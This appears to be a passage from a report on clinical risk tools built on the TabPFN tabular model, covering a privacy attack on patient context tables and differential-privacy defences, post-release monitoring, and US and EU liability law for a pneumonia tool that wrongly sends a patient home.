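An attack's average accuracy understates the risk to the most exposed people. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on TabPFN-3 using clinical records from a study of maternal health. For the most exposed record, the attack was right nearly 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The attacker needs the person's values, similar data to practise on and access to the tool, so a stranger is unlikely to succeed, but an employer, insurer or member of staff might have all three.

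Showing "high risk" instead of "22%" would make the attack harder but would also remove information doctors use. Both teams instead propose differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record can affect the output by more than a set amount. Wahdany and colleagues divide the real patients among several copies of TabPFN, which vote on the outcomes of artificial patients. They add noise to the votes and use the artificial patients as the new context table. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 50% for guessing. It fell from 76.7% to 71.2% with a loose privacy limit and to 55.6% with a strict one. The loose limit gives only a weak mathematical guarantee, although it reduced the success of the one attack they tried against it almost to chance.

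Alrawajfeh and colleagues built the noise into a new model, PrivTab, which compresses the context table into a protected summary and then no longer needs the records. On 33 datasets, it was more accurate than private versions of logistic regression and a neural network when privacy was moderate to strong. PrivTab is a separate model from TabPFN, so a manufacturer that adopted it would have to validate its tool again.

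### Keeping the trail and deleting the patient

A complete audit trail contains every old version of the context table, but data protection law is meant to limit how long anyone keeps identifiable records. Under the EU's GDPR, patients can in some circumstances demand that a hospital or manufacturer erase their data. If the manufacturer removes a patient from the current table, the predictor changes. If it also removes her from the archive, it can no longer exactly reproduce predictions that used her record, including those for other patients.

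The GDPR makes exceptions for data that someone must keep to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. EU device law requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation for at least ten years after selling the last device. A manufacturer can argue that the context table belongs in that documentation because it partly defines the device, but the law doesn't mention context tables, and a data protection authority might disagree.

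A sensible compromise is to remove the patient's record from the live table at the next scheduled release, test the new table like any other, and keep the old one in a sealed archive with a fixed deletion date. Replacing names with codes reduces the harm from a breach, but the records remain personal data for anyone who holds the key. If the archived record must also be deleted, the manufacturer can first measure how much past predictions change without it and keep only that result.

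Storing the processed context instead of the records allows the same attack, because it produces the same predictions. A protected summary like PrivTab's is more promising, because the manufacturer could archive it, delete the records and still reproduce every output. But an investigator could then no longer find a mislabelled patient or see which earlier cases resembled the new one.

### Monitoring after release

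An audit trail helps after something has gone wrong, whereas monitoring is meant to catch problems early. The European and American rules on monitoring after sale don't prescribe particular statistics for a risk model. A plan for the pneumonia tool might look like this, with illustrative limits.

| Measure | Alarm rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for stored test patients | Any change above 0.1 percentage points | One day |
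| Share of missing values in each column | More than 10 points from its usual level for a week | One week |
| Share of patients flagged | Outside its usual range two weeks running | Two weeks |
| Patients going to intensive care, compared with the number predicted | Running total exceeds a limit | Months |
| AUROC and calibration by age, sex and ethnicity | Confidence interval falls wholly outside the accepted range | Months to years |
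| How often doctors overrule the tool | Doubles within a month | One month |

The fastest checks catch technical faults, but slower ones are needed to detect changes in the patients themselves. Suppose a hospital admits 200 pneumonia patients a month and the tool predicts that their average risk of needing intensive care is 15%. About 30 should then need it, with a standard deviation of about 5. A common rule raises an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations from the prediction, which here means above 45. If the true risk rose by a fifth, to 18%, the expected count would be 36 a month and the actual count would exceed 45 in only about one month in 25, so the tool could underestimate risk for two years before anyone noticed.

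A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small excesses:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

zₜ is the month's excess over the prediction, in standard deviations. The total S starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it passes 4. In the example, z averages about 1.2, so the total grows by roughly 0.7 a month and the alarm comes after six or seven months on average. With a well-calibrated tool, the same rule would give a false alarm about once in 28 years. A second sum can be used to detect too few cases, though a shortfall may also mean that doctors are acting on the predictions and keeping patients out of intensive care.

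Each alarm needs a named person to investigate it and a rule for when to suspend the tool. If the cause is a new analyser or a faulty table, the manufacturer can use the audit trail to identify every patient whose prediction was affected, recompute their risks, and tell the hospital which patients the tool should have flagged.

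## Who answers for a harmful prediction

Even when an audit trail shows why a tool gave a wrong risk estimate, someone has to answer for the harm. Accountability is the duty to explain what one did, and why, to a person entitled to ask, such as a patient or a judge. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and legal liability concerns who must pay by law.

Blame, legal liability and the duty to explain often arise separately. A doctor who did everything properly may still owe the family an explanation. A manager who ignores warnings about a tool deserves blame even if, by luck, no patient is harmed and nobody can sue. Some laws make a manufacturer pay for a defect even if it took all reasonable care.

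### A patient sent home

Suppose the manufacturer of the invented pneumonia tool sells another version for emergency departments. This version estimates the risk that a patient will need intensive care or die within a week. If the risk is below 5%, it displays "low risk, consider treatment at home". A 61-year-old man on chemotherapy comes in with a cough and a fever. The tool estimates his risk at 3%, and the doctor sends him home with antibiotics. Two days later he is on a ventilator, and he survives with permanent lung damage.

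The patient's outcome alone doesn't prove the 3% prediction wrong, because about three in every hundred patients with a true risk of 3% deteriorate. But a review of past records finds that about 15% of similar patients on chemotherapy needed intensive care or died. The context table contained no such patients, because the hospitals that supplied it send them straight to a cancer ward. The instructions mention this gap on page 31, but it doesn't appear on the screen.

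| | What they knew | What they could have checked | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | He was on chemotherapy | Whether the tool covered such patients | The decision to send him home |
| Hospital | Its cancer patients come through the emergency department | The tool's predictions on its own past patients | The purchase, the training and the rules for use |
| Manufacturer | The table had no chemotherapy patients | How the tool performed on such patients elsewhere | The table, the threshold, the screen and the instructions |
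| Model supplier | The model returns a probability for any row | How the model behaves when a group is missing | The weights, the software and its documentation |

Most of the blame seems to lie with the manufacturer rather than the supplier, which never saw the table. The manufacturer knew about the gap and could have dealt with it by putting one question on the screen. The doctor shares some of the blame, since fever during chemotherapy is a well-known emergency that she should recognise without any tool.

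### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Applied to this case, the argument runs:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. The cause was the model's output of 3% for this man.
3. Nobody chose that output. It came from weights trained on artificial tables and from patient records that the network combined in a way nobody can follow.
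4. Because the model is opaque, nobody could have foreseen the output either.
5. The model cannot deserve blame, because it doesn't understand what it does.
6. So nobody is responsible.

The second premise is too narrow, because the missing warning and the doctor's decision were also causes. The fourth does not distinguish between a single output and a type of error. The manufacturer could not have foreseen that the tool would give this man 3%, but it could easily have foreseen that a tool with no chemotherapy patients in its table would give some of them wrong predictions. Similarly, a drug company can't tell which patients will react badly to a tablet, but it is still responsible for its trials and warnings. People have duties to test, monitor and carefully choose a tool, and others can check how well they did so without understanding the network.

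Nobody deserves blame for some harmful predictions, just as nobody does for an unforeseeable drug reaction. For example, a tool might do well when its manufacturer tests it on 300 chemotherapy patients, then fail on a man with two rare conditions. Such cases will be more common with an opaque model, since a specialist reading a regression might spot a fault that testing misses. But a manufacturer accepts those extra cases when it picks the opaque model, and that choice is hard to defend if a regression predicts about as well.

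It can also be unclear who was responsible for checking the tool. The doctor assumed that the hospital had checked it, the hospital relied on the manufacturer's validation, and the manufacturer relied on the doctor to read page 31 of the documentation. This could happen with any complicated product, and the remedy is to agree in writing who checks what. The larger effect of opacity is to make fault hard to prove, which the law can do something about.

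### Malpractice in the United States

To win a malpractice case, an American patient must prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused his injury. The standard of care is traditionally custom, meaning the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have. Some states now use what a reasonable doctor would have done as the standard.

The tool's 3% prediction would be a weak defence under either standard, because a careful doctor would have ordered urgent tests. Causation may be harder for the patient to prove, since he must show that admission would probably have spared him the injury. The model's opacity matters little here because the jury judges what the doctor did with what she knew.

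A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, though many American doctors are independent contractors. In many states it also has a duty of its own to choose and maintain safe equipment. A patient could argue that the hospital breached that duty by buying this tool without testing it on its own patient records.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Legal scholars have worried that malpractice law would punish doctors for following unusual advice from AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this concern with 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four versions of a case in which an AI system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or five times that dose, and the doctor accepts or rejects the advice. In every version, the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether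 a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a high rating implies a low risk of liability.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and added German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Advice and decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
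|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, but its other figures imply 6.07.)

Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. Rejecting unusual advice, and so giving standard care, did not clearly protect the doctor. If normal practice was to keep the man in hospital, his doctor accepted unusual advice, which these ratings suggest neither helped nor hurt her much.

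The size of the effect is uncertain. Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71 between the two studies. Whenever the doctor in the story rejected the advice, the advice turned out to be right, so participants may partly have been punishing her for being wrong when the machine was right. They also read a short text on their own, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and then argue with one another.

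In two experiments on radiology, people judged whether radiologists were liable. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first, in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, participants were less likely to find a radiologist liable if he had agreed with the AI, and they blamed him less if they learned how often the AI was wrong.

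In the second, with 282 participants, the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that 74.7% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. When he had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, 52.9% did, close to the 56.3% for a case without AI. Having doctors record their own judgement before the pneumonia tool shows its prediction might therefore also protect them in court.

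The man's doctor might get some protection from having agreed with the tool. That is troubling because it would give doctors a legal reason to go along with predictions they doubt, in addition to the automation bias seen in the experiments on clinicians. None of the juror studies varied how much of the AI's reasoning the doctor could see, so they don't show whether jurors would judge her differently for using an opaque model.

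### Suing the manufacturer in the United States

American product liability law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product, since the traditional definition covers tangible goods. The trend favours patients. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app's design to go ahead.

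In many states, a patient who alleges a design defect must describe a reasonable alternative design. The man could do so without examining the network's internal workings, by describing a version of the tool that includes a question about chemotherapy and then gives no prediction. His claim about warnings is harder. A manufacturer of medical products generally has to warn the doctor, not the patient, and this manufacturer gave the doctor a warning on page 31. The jury would have to decide whether a warning there was adequate when the screen displayed "consider treatment at home".

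FDA authorisation might not block the claim. The Supreme Court has held that federal law bars many state-law claims over devices that went through the agency's strictest review, but has generally allowed them for devices cleared through the 510(k) route. The law is less settled for devices authorised through the newer De Novo route.

### The federal rule on discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* lists the protected grounds as race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability. A 2024 rule explicitly applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, the term covers paper flowcharts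 as well as software. The rule binds the hospital using the tool, not the company that made it. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure a protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

The rule was still in force in mid-2026. A federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of it in October 2025, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The US health department (HHS) lists those parts in its *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. The provision on decision support tools is not on the list.

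The pneumonia tool uses age, so a hospital would have to examine it. The duty to search is less suited to opaque models than it seems, because it depends on which columns a tool has. A TabPFN tool with no column for ethnicity can still be less accurate for an ethnic group that barely appears in its context table. The general ban on discrimination might cover that, but the hospital has no specific duty to look for it. The man with cancer could perhaps argue that the tool failed him because of a disability, though it is doubtful that an unintended error of this kind would count as discrimination.

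### The European Union's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and defines software as a product, a question that still divides American courts. It covers products first placed on the EU market or put into service there after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. Tools already on sale by then generally stay under the old law.

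The patient must prove that the tool was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. He does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong prediction therefore does not prove a defect, since nobody can expect a risk estimate to be right about everyone. A tool is much more likely to count as defective if it gives doctors reassuring predictions about a group it has no data on, without a warning on the screen.

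Claims against the doctor and the hospital still fall under national law and normally require fault. But a hospital could become a manufacturer under the Directive if it builds a tool for its own use or substantially modifies one outside the manufacturer's control. Replacing the context table with local patients' data without the manufacturer's agreement might well count as a substantial modification if it makes the tool riskier.

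The rules on evidence matter most for opaque models. If the patient makes a plausible case, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose its relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. That would include the log, the validation reports and probably a description of the context table. The court must consider trade secrets and the interests of third parties, such as the patients in the table, and can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.

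The court must presume that the tool was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence;
- the patient shows that the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- he shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

A further presumption is well suited to neural networks. It applies if, despite disclosure, the patient faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The patient must still show that the defect or the link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise.

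The man on chemotherapy may not need the presumption, because page 31 and the context table already show what went wrong. It would matter more to a patient with no unusual features who also got a prediction of 3%. Suppose his expert finds ten similar patients who deteriorated despite low predictions, but can't say why the network underestimated their risk. With the presumption, he might not have to explain the network. The manufacturer could respond with evidence that the tool was well calibrated in several hundred patients like him, so a manufacturer that uses an opaque model needs good test records to defend itself.

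Opacity is unlikely to excuse the manufacturer. The Directive exempts a manufacturer that proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This standard is objective, and a simple test on chemotherapy patients would have revealed the defect. The manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if a software update under its control caused it.

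### How far member states have got

The directive takes effect through national laws, which are due by 9 December 2026. A summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing theirs. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress.

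Germany has since transposed the Directive too. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that parliament passed the law on 8 October and that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. On 4 December, Austria had a ministry's draft but no bill before parliament. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally can't rely on the Directive directly against a private manufacturer and would have to sue under the old national law. Courts must read that law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows.

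The national laws should be nearly identical, because the Directive forbids stricter or milder rules except where it allows them. But Reed Smith points out that Finland will not let manufacturers use the limits of scientific knowledge as a defence, and that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording for how difficult it must be for a patient to prove a claim. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first court rulings will show when a software error justifies compensation.

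### What the model supplier could owe

The Directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component made the whole product defective. A pretrained model probably counts as a component. BVMed (2026), an association of medical technology companies, lists AI systems as software in its slides on the German bill but excludes bare source code. The list does not mention files of weights, but a package that loads the weights and returns predictions looks like software in the ordinary sense.

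The supplier is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product. That defence would protect the supplier here, because the manufacturer chose the table and wrote the screen. The result is usually similar under American law, unless the component itself was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product.

The outcome would be different if the supplier's software had mixed up two columns without warning. The man could then claim his full compensation from either company, and the companies would divide the cost between themselves. The supplier would find it hard to argue that medical use was unforeseeable, because Prior Labs publicises medical applications of its model.

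Developers try to limit this exposure through their licences. The licence for TabPFN v2 is based on Apache 2.0, which supplies software without warranties and excludes liability as far as the law allows. Such terms can decide which of the two companies bears the loss, but under the Directive no contract can limit what either owes the injured patient.

The manufacturer can also agree not to reclaim compensation from the supplier of a faulty software component. The Directive expressly upholds this waiver if the supplier, counted together with its linked companies, was a small enterprise when it put the component on the market. Prior Labs could not use this provision for versions released after it becomes part of SAP.

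The Directive exempts free and open-source software only if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. Januschewsky, who develops software, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify. The same doubt applies to model weights that a company gives away while selling a stronger version of the model.

### What patients are owed

The man might reasonably ask whether anyone should have told him about the tool, and what explanation he can demand now.

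The EU's AI Act gives the patient little help. Its right to an explanation covers emergency triage but not medical devices in general, and the same limit applies to its duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. Triage usually means sorting patients by urgency when they arrive, so a tool that advises on sending them home probably isn't covered, though a court could disagree. Even if the right applied, the hospital would have to explain only the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, which it can do without explaining how the network works.

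Data protection law may offer more. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of significant decisions made solely by automated means. This right normally doesn't apply when a doctor is involved in the decision. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself be an automated decision if the person who receives it draws strongly on it. A doctor who sent home nearly everyone below 5% would come close to doing so. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not. A TabPFN manufacturer can produce such an explanation by rerunning the tool with altered values.

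The United States has no general federal duty to tell patients about a prediction tool. Informed consent law mainly concerns the risks of a treatment and its alternatives. Some states go further. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis.

Hospitals use many risk calculators without telling patients, and a line about AI on an admission form would help few of them. Telling patients is more useful when the prediction weighs heavily in a decision and they may have information it left out. If the doctor had told the man that a computer had estimated his risk at 3%, he might have asked whether the estimate took his chemotherapy into account.

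The hospital owes him an account of what happened, whatever the law requires. It should tell him that the doctor used a tool, what the tool predicted, how much the prediction influenced her, that the tool's makers had no data on patients like him, and what will change. A SHAP chart of the 3% prediction would leave out the main fact, because the tool had no column for chemotherapy.
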